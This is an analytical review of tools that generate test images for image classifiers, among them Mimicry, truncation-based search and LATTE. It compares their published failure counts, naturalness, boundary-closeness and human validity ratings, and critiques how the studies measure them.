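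Mzoughi and colleagues ran each tool on 1,000 correctly classified seed images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The third column of the table gives the share of seeds for which the tool found at least one misclassification, and the fourth gives the share of all generated images that the classifier got wrong. They treat a low LPIPS distance between a generated image and its seed as a sign of naturalness, and measure diversity by the standard deviation of the size of the pixel changes.

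| Dataset | Tool | Seeds with a failure | Images misclassified | LPIPS | Diversity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71% | 38% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99% | 99% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 16 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89% | 89% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72% | 6% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
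| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 84% | 84% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52% | 80% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34% | 2% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 43% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32% | 32% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

No tool is best on every dataset and measure. DeepFault is nearly useless on MNIST but finds the most failures on CIFAR-10, where its images also look least like their seeds. DeepHunter finds a failure for most seeds on the two smaller datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the classifier correctly classifies 94 of every 100 images DeepHunter makes.

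Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which find more failures tend to make less natural images. The ImageNet results mostly fit this, but on MNIST, AdvGAN has both the most failures and the lowest LPIPS. A low LPIPS is also an odd definition of naturalness, because it only means that the image resembles its seed.

The diversity column is even harder to interpret because, like the measure in the DeepXplore experiment, it compares each image only with its own seed. SINVAD's high values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that its changes vary in size, but they don't show that those changes expose different faults.

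The time per image depends on how many images the training time is spread over. Mzoughi and colleagues timed each tool on ten seeds, and they attribute SINVAD's slowness on the small datasets mainly to training its VAE. If training took six minutes, as Maryam and colleagues measured for an MNIST VAE on other equipment, it would account for 36 of the 58 seconds per image. It would add less than half a second per image if spread over 1,000 seeds.

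SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is the clearest example in the table of a misleading result. Mzoughi and colleagues tried and failed to adapt its VAE to large photographs, and it produced meaningless output such as black images. The classifier can't give a black image the right class, so every seed counted as a failure. In GIFTBench, the same weakness lowers the score. Its first step checks the regenerated image as well as the original photograph, so an ImageNet VAE that generates poor images loses 75 to 86 of its 100 seeds before the search begins.

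## Mimicry: tests near the boundary between two classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that searches for images to which the classifier gives equal scores for two classes. These images lie on the decision boundary, and sometimes nobody can say which of the two classes is correct. GIFTBench, by contrast, stops searching as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.

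### Why testers look near a boundary

Programmers often make mistakes at the limits of a condition, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most". Boundary testing therefore concentrates on those limits. Weißl and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two integers. For each integer, the tester picks the smallest allowed value, the second smallest, an ordinary value, the second largest and the largest. Trying every combination takes only 5 × 5 = 25 tests.

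A classifier has no written limits, but its decision boundary can still be in the wrong place. According to Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, a good classifier's boundary between 4s and 9s passes through the images that could be either digit. If the boundary runs among the clear 4s instead, the classifier mislabels every clear 4 between the boundary and the ambiguous images as a 9. Adding these mislabeled 4s to the training set, with the correct label, should improve the classifier, but adding ambiguous images may not.

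When a classifier gives 4 and 9 equal scores, the image may be a clear 4, a shape that could be either digit, or not a digit at all. A tester can't tell which from the scores alone, because they describe only that classifier's response.

### Images with more than one correct class

Weiss and colleagues write $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and call an image truly ambiguous if this probability is above zero for more than one class. Under this definition, a 4 with a 1% chance of being a 9 is truly ambiguous, so any practical use needs a higher threshold.

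Ordinary datasets contain few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its scores over the classes. They considered only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. The rest were unreadable or were clear digits that were hard for the classifier. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that the labellers all agreed on more than 80% of the images.

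Weiss and colleagues therefore built AmbiGuess, which generates ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. For each pair of classes, it trains autoencoders on only those two, because in a latent space with all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s might cross the 4s. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so a point near (0, 0) decodes into a mixture of the two. A second network estimates the probability of each class at that point, which gives the image a label such as 55% "3" and 45% "8". For their test sets, they kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

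They then tested four network designs, with and without AmbiGuess images in the training set:

| Dataset | Training images | More probable class ranked first | Intended pair ranked first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary and ambiguous | 53% | 95% |
| MNIST | ordinary only | 42% | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary and ambiguous | 51% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary only | 32% | 14% |

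An accuracy near 50% is expected for images that could be either of two classes. The 95% is less convincing than it looks, because those classifiers were trained on images and labels from the same generator. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits ranked the intended pair on top for just a third of the images, though the images were also unfamiliar to them. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images per dataset themselves and found few bad digits, but left an experiment with human judges to future work.

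They also measured how well automatic checks separate ambiguous MNIST images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The entropy of the classifier's scores reached 0.97. A VAE's reconstruction error, which SelfOracle uses, reached only 0.62, although it detected pictures of clothing perfectly. A validator based on reconstruction error is therefore unlikely to remove ambiguous tests. But entropy doesn't help with boundary tests, because the search deliberately makes the classifier uncertain about every image, including the clear ones. Duan and colleagues also saw entropy rise on MNIST as their search moved away from its seeds.

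### Scoring a classifier on an ambiguous image

Accuracy requires one correct class per image. For ambiguous images, a tester can instead ask many people and compare the classifier's scores with the distribution of their answers. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) does this on CIFAR-10H. If $q_c$ is the share of people who choose class $c$ and $p_c$ is the classifier's score, the cross-entropy is

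$$H(q,p) = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c.$$

Part of this number comes from the disagreement among people, which no classifier can avoid. Subtracting that part leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(q,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero only when the scores match the answers exactly. The Brier score, $\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$, has the same property. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses cross-entropy as its main measure and the other two in support. All three are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities.

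Suppose 30 of 50 people read an image as a 4 and 20 read it as a 9. Four hypothetical classifiers would score as follows:

| Score for "4" | Score for "9" | Score for "7" | By majority vote | KL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | correct | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | wrong | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | wrong | 3.93 | 1.46 |

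The majority vote treats the third classifier, which is nearly right, the same as the fourth, which is the only one to predict a 7. It also doesn't detect the second classifier's overconfidence.

The KL divergence suits boundary tests particularly well because it hardly depends on which class has the slightly higher score. On the boundary between 4 and 9, the classifier gives each class about 0.5. If everyone sees a 4, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If half the people see a 4 and half see a 9, the divergence is zero, and the boundary is where it should be.

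Collecting the answers is expensive. CIFAR-10H has about 51 answers per image, according to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asks each person how probable the different classes are and gets similar distributions from far fewer people.

### How Mimicry mixes two classes

Mimicry uses a class-conditional StyleGAN trained on the same dataset as the classifier. This GAN first converts a random vector and the desired class into an intermediate latent code $w$, which has a separate part for each layer. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts mostly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. The search works as follows:

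1. Generate an image of the chosen class, and draw a new one if the classifier doesn't predict that class.
2. Take the class with the second-highest score as the rival, and generate a latent code for it.
3. Mix the two codes, with a separate weight $\kappa_l$ for each layer $l$:

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_{source,l} + (1-\kappa_l)\, w_{rival,l}.$$

4. Generate the image, read the classifier's scores, and let an evolutionary algorithm improve the weights.

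If the source is a blue car and the rival a white truck, giving the source a weight of 0.2 in the early layers and 0.9 in the last ones should produce an image shaped mostly like the truck but still bluish. SINVAD's VAE has only one latent vector, so it can't control shape and colour separately.

With $y_s$ and $y_r$ as the scores for the source and the rival, the search minimises

$$\frac{|y_s - y_r|}{y_s + y_r}.$$

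Scores of 0.70 and 0.25 give 0.47, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. The formula ignores all other classes, so 0.10 and 0.10 give 0, the best possible value, even if a third class has the remaining 0.80. A second objective rewards weights that differ from earlier ones, to keep the search from settling on one mixture too soon. It doesn't guarantee varied tests, because it compares the weights rather than the images.

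Mimicry needs only the classifier's scores, not its internals. The rival class can change during the search if another boundary is closer. The final image may be on either side of the boundary, so it is not necessarily misclassified. DeepJanus instead returns a pair of images, one on each side.

### How close the images come to the boundary

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus, using the same network design for all five datasets. Each tool generated ten images per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions per image. The ImageNet tests covered only the first ten classes, which are fish, sharks, rays and birds. DeepJanus could not run on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because it has no way to generate such photographs.

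Mimicry's images brought the classifier's scores closest to a 0.5–0.5 split on every dataset, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST was not statistically significant. The evaluation also counted how often the original class dropped out of the top two, because such an image is useless for testing that class's boundary.

| Dataset | Original class lost: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Seconds per 15,000 predictions: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
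|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 2% | 79 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 5% | 13% | 77 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 28% | 78 | 3.5 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – | 81 | 4.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | – | 413 | 7.8 | – |

The gap in Mimicry's formula evidently causes little trouble in practice. But the comparison somewhat favours Mimicry, the only one of the three that targets a particular pair of classes. SINVAD also left most of its budget unused on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because it makes smaller changes when it isn't progressing and eventually stops. On ImageNet, SINVAD is about 50 times faster per prediction, so a tester could have restarted it many times while Mimicry made one image.

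### What people saw in the images

For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised, or none.

| Dataset | Tool | Original class | Rival class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 94% |
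| Fashion-MNIST | SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 82% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 67% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 71% |

Mimicry's images were the most recognisable on four of the five datasets and tied with SINVAD's on ImageNet. Mimicry preserved the original class best on only two, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. DeepJanus looks better on MNIST for a tester who wants true misclassifications, because people mostly still saw the original digit in its images while the classifier was close to changing its prediction.

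The near-even split for Mimicry on MNIST could have arisen in two ways. Each image may have looked like both digits, in which case the classifier's equal scores were appropriate, the tests revealed no fault, and the KL divergence would be near zero for every image. Or half the images may have clearly shown one digit and half the other, in which case equal scores were badly wrong for every image and the KL divergence would be near 0.69. Twenty answers per image are enough to tell these cases apart, but the published averages are the same for both.

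On ImageNet, people recognised some class in 71% of their answers for Mimicry but named the original or rival class in only 25%. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing two classes can produce unfamiliar objects at this resolution, whereas SINVAD's blurring leaves enough of the original visible. The choice of classes probably also contributed. Three of the ten are sharks and two are rays, and many people would struggle to tell a tiger shark from a great white even in a real photograph.

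Several of Mimicry's developers later used it as a baseline for HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool. Weissl and colleagues report that tools which mix or perturb latent codes often leave visible distortions, and that people rated HyNeA's images up to 90% more realistic.

### Moving latent codes towards the average

If mixing produces malformed images, a tester can start from more typical ones. Merabishvili and colleagues do this with truncation, which moves each latent code toward the average code, keeping only a fraction $\psi$ of the difference, before the search mixes that latent code with a rival code.

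Codes near the average tend to give images like many of those in the training set, which the GAN has learned to draw well. Codes far from it give rarer images, and more of these come out malformed. A smaller $\psi$ therefore makes images more typical. It also makes them more alike. If truncation turns the codes $w_1$ and $w_2$ into $w'_1$ and $w'_2$, the difference between them shrinks by the same factor:

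$$w'_1 - w'_2 = \psi\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

At $\psi = 0.6$, the distance between any two codes shrinks by 40%, and at $\psi = 0$ all the codes would be identical. The visible differences may not shrink by the same proportion, so the study measured them separately, as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of images.

### How LPIPS measures variety

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations. If $\hat y^l_{hw}$ and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ are the two images' activations at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, scaled to unit length, the distance is

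$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| a_l \odot \left(\hat y^l_{hw} - \hat y^l_{0hw}\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$, and the numbers $a_l$ weight its channels. The formula averages the differences over all positions in each layer and adds up the averages.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. People saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the version that looked closer to the original. On average, an individual person agreed with the others' choices 73.9% of the time. Even before the weights were fitted, distances from three standard networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the plain $\ell_2$ distance between pixels.

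LPIPS is thus a reasonable measure of how much blurring or recolouring has changed a picture. Using it to compare two different digits goes beyond those experiments, which used colour patches of 64 × 64 pixels. Values from different datasets are also hard to compare, so an average of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on MNIST doesn't mean the CIFAR-10 tests are twice as varied.

### What truncation changed

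Merabishvili and colleagues used Mimicry's GANs but a simpler search for the smallest amount of mixing that changes the prediction while keeping the image similar to its source. They tried fixed values of $\psi$ and the adaptive schedule, which lowers $\psi$ separately for each seed, but never below 0.5. They also tried a search without mixing, which lowers $\psi$ until the prediction changes. In each setting, they collected 25 images with a changed prediction.

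Two assessors saw each image with its source class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class. This is stricter than asking whether the image is a valid example of any class, because a 4 that has become a clean 9 fails. Every accepted image is therefore a true misclassification, though knowing the source class may have made the assessors more lenient.

| Dataset | Setting | Seeds sampled | Accepted, of 25 | Average LPIPS |
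|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no truncation | 504 | 11 (44%) | 0.194 |
| MNIST | $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 |
| MNIST | adaptive | 161 | 15 (60%) | 0.252 |
| MNIST | truncation only | 499 | 19 (76%) | 0.156 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no truncation | 431 | 23 (92%) | 0.240 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $\psi = 0.6$ | 392 | 24 (96%) | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adaptive | 169 | 22 (88%) | 0.214 |
| Fashion-MNIST | truncation only | 93 | 25 (100%) | 0.227 |
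| CIFAR-10 | no truncation | 275 | 13 (52%) | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\psi = 0.6$ | 158 | 17 (68%) | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 255 | 13 (52%) | 0.421 |
| CIFAR-10 | truncation only | 266 | 16 (64%) | 0.386 |

On all three datasets, $\psi = 0.6$ raised the number of accepted images and lowered their variety, as the formula suggests. The clearest gain was on MNIST, from 11 to 20 accepted images out of 25. If truncation made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about one time in fifty, but 0.6 was also the best of the five fixed values tried, which makes a chance result more likely. The results also do not follow a smooth trend. At $\psi = 0.9$, LPIPS on MNIST was 0.224, higher than without truncation, even though the codes were closer together. These averages cover only the accepted images, 12 at $\psi = 0.9$ and 11 without truncation, so one odd digit can shift them noticeably.

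Without truncation, the search would have discarded the seeds that produced 12 of the adaptive schedule's 15 accepted MNIST images. Those seeds were probably more unusual, which may explain the higher LPIPS. The schedule helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where its results were almost the same as without truncation. A fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 needed only 118 seeds for 16 accepted CIFAR-10 images. On Fashion-MNIST, the schedule used fewer seeds but did not improve acceptance or variety.

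The study also reports a fault rate, which the text defines as the share of human-validated images that the classifier gets wrong. That share would always be 100%, since every candidate already had a changed prediction. The rates in the table are instead the accepted images divided by the seeds sampled, which is a useful measure of how many true misclassifications a tester gets per seed. For MNIST, they are 2.2% (11/504) without truncation, 4.4% (20/455) at $\psi = 0.6$, and 9.3% (15/161) with the adaptive schedule.

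People inspected 25 images in every setting, which came to 2.3 images per true misclassification without truncation, 1.7 with the adaptive schedule and 1.25 at $\psi = 0.6$. Of these settings, $\psi = 0.6$ therefore required the least human effort per misclassification. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude from the seed counts that the adaptive schedule minimises human effort, but a seed is only a random vector and is trivial to generate. The schedule also saves less computing time than the seed counts suggest, because it may render a seed at up to nine values of $\psi$ before using or discarding it. For MNIST, the fixed value therefore suits a tester who is short of assessors, and the adaptive schedule suits one who mainly wants variety.

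Truncation without mixing needs no second class and did surprisingly well, especially on Fashion-MNIST. In one published MNIST example, the assessors rejected the image at $\psi = 1$, although the classifier gave it the intended label. They accepted the image at $\psi = 0.55$, which the classifier misclassified. This failure is more worrying than one on a strange shape because the image at $\psi = 0.55$ is the more typical of the two.

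## LATTE: fast generation with changed predictions counted as failures

Mimicry can generate thousands of images to produce a single test, because it needs the classifier's scores before it can improve the next mixture. LATTE, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, moves a seed part of the way towards an image of another class once and uses the result without searching for a better one. This makes it very fast, but no step checks whether the result still belongs to the seed's class.

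### One step towards another image

LATTE makes a test with a VQ-VAE as follows:

1. Encode the seed, a real image that the classifier gets right.
2. Pick one of the other classes at random, then a random image of that class, called the anchor, and encode it too.
3. Move from the seed's latent representation a fixed part of the way towards the anchor's.
4. Replace each resulting vector with the nearest entry in the VQ-VAE's learned codebook.
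5. Decode the result into an image and give it to the classifier.

Duan and colleagues divide the line from seed to anchor into ten equal segments. A number $E$, the exploration degree, sets how many of them to cover:

$$z_{mut} = z_{seed} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{anchor} - z_{seed}).$$

Suppose the codebook contained only the entries (1, 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 1), with the seed at the first and the anchor at the last. With $E = 2$, the point lands at (0.8, 0.2), which is closest to (1, 0), so step 4 returns it to the seed. With $E = 3$, it lands at (0.7, 0.3), and step 4 moves it to (0.6, 0.5). A VQ-VAE normally represents an image with many such vectors, and a longer move changes more of them.

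Duan and colleagues' argument that the codebook keeps tests close to the training data is only partly convincing. Each entry is typical of some part of a training image, but nothing ensures that the combination is typical too. The codebook also doesn't ensure that a test keeps its seed's label. In the example, snapping took the point farther from the seed than the move alone had.

The anchor sets the direction, so one seed can produce thousands of different tests. Generating them doesn't involve the classifier, and a tester can reuse the same images on the classifier's next version.

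### How far to move

At $E = 5$ the point is halfway to an image of another class. Duan and colleagues made 5 the maximum because images beyond $E = 5$ increasingly resembled the anchor. When they compared values from 1 to 5, the number of changed predictions rose with $E$ but began to level off at 3 or 4, while the images kept moving away from their seeds. On MNIST with the small network LeNet-5, the average distance from the seed (on a scale explained below) was 0.11 at $E = 3$ and about 0.29 at $E = 5$. Going from 3 to 5 therefore more than doubled the distance but added few failures, and Duan and colleagues chose $E = 3$ as the default.

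That choice is sensible, but neither of the two automatic measurements it balances shows at which step people stop seeing the seed's class. $E$ is also a fraction, so the same value can mean moves of different lengths. Three tenths of the way from a 4 to a similar 9 is probably a much shorter move than three tenths of the way to a 0.

### Counts and seconds

The main comparison is with SINVAD, which searches a VAE for the nearest point where the prediction changes, and Mimicry, which mixes two classes in a StyleGAN. Each tool started from the same 100 correctly classified seeds.

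| Dataset and classifier | Changed predictions: SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE | Seconds: SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 | 11.8 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 | 13.5 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 | 13.1 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 | 68.4 | 214.3 | 53.7 |
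| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 | 72.3 | 198.4 | 51.3 |

LATTE changed the prediction at least once for every seed, Mimicry for 98% or 99% of them, and SINVAD for 29% to 44%.

Duan and colleagues do not make clear how many images these counts are out of. They write that they made 10,000 tests for each seed, which would be a million per classifier, but they also give the total as 10,000. The reported times are for 10,000 images, and the counts most likely are too, which would mean that about 30% of LATTE's MNIST images changed the prediction. If 10,000 is the total, each seed gets only 100 images, which is too few for the other two tools because they improve their images step by step. Mimicry's developers allowed 15,000 predictions for each test.

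Some of the counts are also unclear. The discussion of $E$ gives over 4,300 changed predictions for LeNet-5 at $E = 3$, while the main table has 2,875. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing*, presents a similar tool called Argus. Argus's error rates for a move of three tenths are 55.13% and 48.02% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 61.37% and 62.84% on the two ImageNet ones. These are exactly LATTE's four counts divided by 10,000. But the Argus experiment used 10 seeds rather than LATTE's 100, 50 ImageNet classes rather than 1,000, and a ResNet18 with 85.24% accuracy rather than 88.31%. Duan and colleagues don't explain the match, so it is unclear which experiment the four counts come from.

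LATTE is fast because it can decode and classify large batches at once, whereas SINVAD and Mimicry need the classifier's output before they can make the next images. This makes LATTE's lead over Mimicry believable, but its lead over SINVAD is less certain. When Weißl and colleagues timed SINVAD on MNIST, it took the equivalent of 2.2 seconds for 10,000 predictions, a quarter of LATTE's time, though on different equipment. None of these times include training the generative model.

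### What a changed prediction shows

LATTE counts a test $x'$ as a failure if the prediction differs from the one on its seed $x$:

$$f_{pred}(x') \neq f_{pred}(x).$$

All the seeds are correctly classified, so $f_{pred}(x)$ equals the seed's true class $O(x)$. If the new image keeps that class, the condition identifies exactly the classifier's mistakes. But if a 4 has turned into a 9, the condition counts the correct answer "9" as a failure and accepts the wrong answer "4".

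Duan and colleagues give two reasons for using this condition anyway. It needs no labels for the new images, so a program can evaluate 10,000 tests in seconds. They also consider instability a defect in itself, because a classifier is too sensitive if a small, harmless alteration changes its answer. However, they state that they do not interpret changed answers as "definitive semantic errors".

The first reason is sound, but the second holds only if the alteration is harmless, which is uncertain when the image moves towards another class. As a 4 is altered into a 9, the prediction should change at some point, and the classifier fails if it changes too early or too late. Stability alone doesn't show that a classifier is any good, since one that answers "4" to every image never changes its prediction.

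The published figures also suggest that the count is a poor measure of a classifier's quality. In each of the three pairs, LATTE changed more predictions for the classifier with the higher test accuracy, so a developer who chose the one with fewer changes would have picked the less accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10, for example, LATTE changed 5,513 predictions for VGG16, which has an accuracy of 89.43%, and 4,802 for ResNet18, which has an accuracy of 88.31%. The accuracies within each pair differ by two percentage points at most, so the pattern may be due to chance.

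### Variety that comes from the anchors

Duan and colleagues measure variety by the number of different wrong classes the classifier predicts for each seed, and LATTE came first on every dataset. They published these results only as a chart, but the Argus paper gives numbers for LATTE. With a move of 0.3, LATTE found an average of 7.5 of the nine possible wrong digits per MNIST seed for one classifier and 8.6 for the other. For the two ImageNet classifiers, it found an average of 46.7 and 41.3 of the 49 possible wrong classes per seed.

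This could mean the classifiers fail in many different ways. But the anchors come evenly from all the other classes, so it could also mean the images have taken on the anchors' features. If every image turned completely into its anchor, a perfect classifier would predict all nine other digits, and the variety score would be as high as possible.

Counting how often the new prediction is the anchor's own class would help to separate the two explanations. If LATTE moves a 4 towards a 9 and the classifier predicts a 7, the prediction is probably a mistake. If the classifier predicts a 9, a person has to look at the image to decide. Duan and colleagues do not report this count.

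### Two classifiers that disagree

In a second experiment, LATTE uses differential testing with two classifiers. The seeds are images on which the two agree, and each tool makes 10,000 images. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of disagreements possible on 10,000 ordinary images, given the two classifiers' error rates.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE | Most possible on ordinary images |
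|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 | 229 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 | 1,418 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 | 826 |

LATTE was not meaningfully faster than CIT4DNN, which spreads its tests over combinations of latent coordinates. LATTE took between 8.7 and 9.8 seconds, and CIT4DNN took between 8.8 and 11.2 seconds.

A disagreement between the two classifiers, unlike a changed prediction, is evidence of an error even if the image no longer shows its seed's class, provided that the image has one correct class. That is doubtful for many of these images. If all 10,000 SVHN images were clear digits, at least one of the two classifiers would be wrong on half of them, although both classify about 96% of ordinary house numbers correctly. LATTE may have found a serious weakness that the classifiers share, but its images contain features of two classes by design, and a house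 number that is part 3 and part 8 would make two good classifiers disagree just as easily.

The measure of variety is better in this experiment. Ten classes form 45 possible pairs, and Duan and colleagues counted how many the classifiers confused. They repeated the count with the same number of disagreements from each tool, so LATTE could not score higher merely by producing more. LATTE still covered the most pairs on all three datasets, while SINVAD's disagreements were concentrated on a few pairs.

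### What semantic drift can measure

To check that the single-classifier tests stay close to their seeds, Duan and colleagues use DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images without any class labels. It turns each image into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The semantic drift of a test is the cosine distance between its features and those of its seed:

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\phi(x')\|_2}.$$

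The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE's images have the lowest average distance from their seeds on every dataset, so its higher failure counts don't come from larger changes, at least as measured by DINOv2. But the distances for different methods overlap a lot. On MNIST, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for both LATTE and SINVAD, more than twice the gap between their averages, so many of LATTE's images are farther from their seeds than many of SINVAD's.

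The table doesn't show whether a drift of 0.112 is small enough for a 4 to remain a 4. To judge that, we would need at least the typical distance between two real 4s and the typical distance between a real 4 and a similar 9. If two 4s in different handwriting were typically 0.20 apart and a 4 and a similar 9 only 0.10 (both numbers are invented), we couldn't tell from a drift of 0.112 whether the label still held. In the experiments with $E$ on ImageNet, images from halfway to another class had an average drift below 0.18, so even a low value on this scale can correspond to a large step towards another class.

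A distance between DINOv2 features should handle a moved object better than a pixel distance does, but DINOv2 has no information about which differences matter for the task. A feature distance can still be useful if someone has compared it with human verdicts. Ghobari and colleagues did this for their power-grid photographs, but there is no such comparison for LATTE's drift.

### Images that have only passed through the VQ-VAE

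LATTE's seeds are real photographs and digits that the classifier labels correctly, but every test image has been through the encoder, codebook and decoder. Reconstruction alone can change a prediction, as it did for most of the ImageNet seeds passed through GIFTBench's VAE.

A control with $E = 0$ would measure this effect because it encodes and decodes the seed without moving it, but Duan and colleagues don't report one. They compared an ordinary VAE with three VQ-VAEs only by how closely the images matched the training data, and all three VQ-VAEs did better. They didn't report how many seeds kept the same prediction after encoding and decoding.

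The Argus results suggest that the effect could be large. A move of only one tenth changed 21% of predictions for LeNet-5, which gets fewer than 2% of ordinary digits wrong, and 37% to 38% for the two ImageNet classifiers. Reconstruction may account for part of this. But replacing Argus's VQ-VAE with an ordinary VAE made the images look less like their seeds and still lowered the share of changed predictions on CIFAR-10 from 40% to 32%, so poor reconstruction evidently doesn't always produce more failures.

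An error on a reconstructed image can still be a true misclassification if people recognise the image. But the error would then be unrelated to the anchor, and all the tests from one seed might expose the same mistake.

### How many of the 2,982 are true misclassifications?

The LATTE study has no human ratings. For Argus, ten students compared ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images generated by each tool with their originals. With a move of three tenths, Argus averaged above 3 on a scale from 1 ("poor") to 4 ("excellent"), while four other tools, including DLFuzz, mostly averaged below 2. The students rated realism and similarity but did not say what the images showed. A tool's images can get low ratings even when people still recognize what they show. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, people still saw the original digit in 99% of DLFuzz's valid MNIST images.

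Retraining gives some indirect evidence that Argus's labels are mostly right. When the researchers added 1,000 Argus-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 85.24% to 88.02%. Adding 1,000 real images raised it only to 85.72%. The larger gain would be surprising if most of the generated images had wrong labels. But 1,000 images are only 2% of that training set, so a moderate share of wrong labels might do little harm.

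For LATTE, one can only assume a range of label-preservation rates. Published rates for latent-space tools on MNIST include 36% and 58% for SINVAD, from two studies, and 46% for Mimicry. The table applies several possible rates to the counts for LeNet-4.

| Assumed share that keeps its label | LATTE | Mimicry | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,982 | 2,451 | 322 |
| 80% | 2,386 | 1,961 | 258 |
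| 60% | 1,789 | 1,471 | 193 |
| 40% | 1,193 | 980 | 129 |
| 20% | 596 | 490 | 64 |

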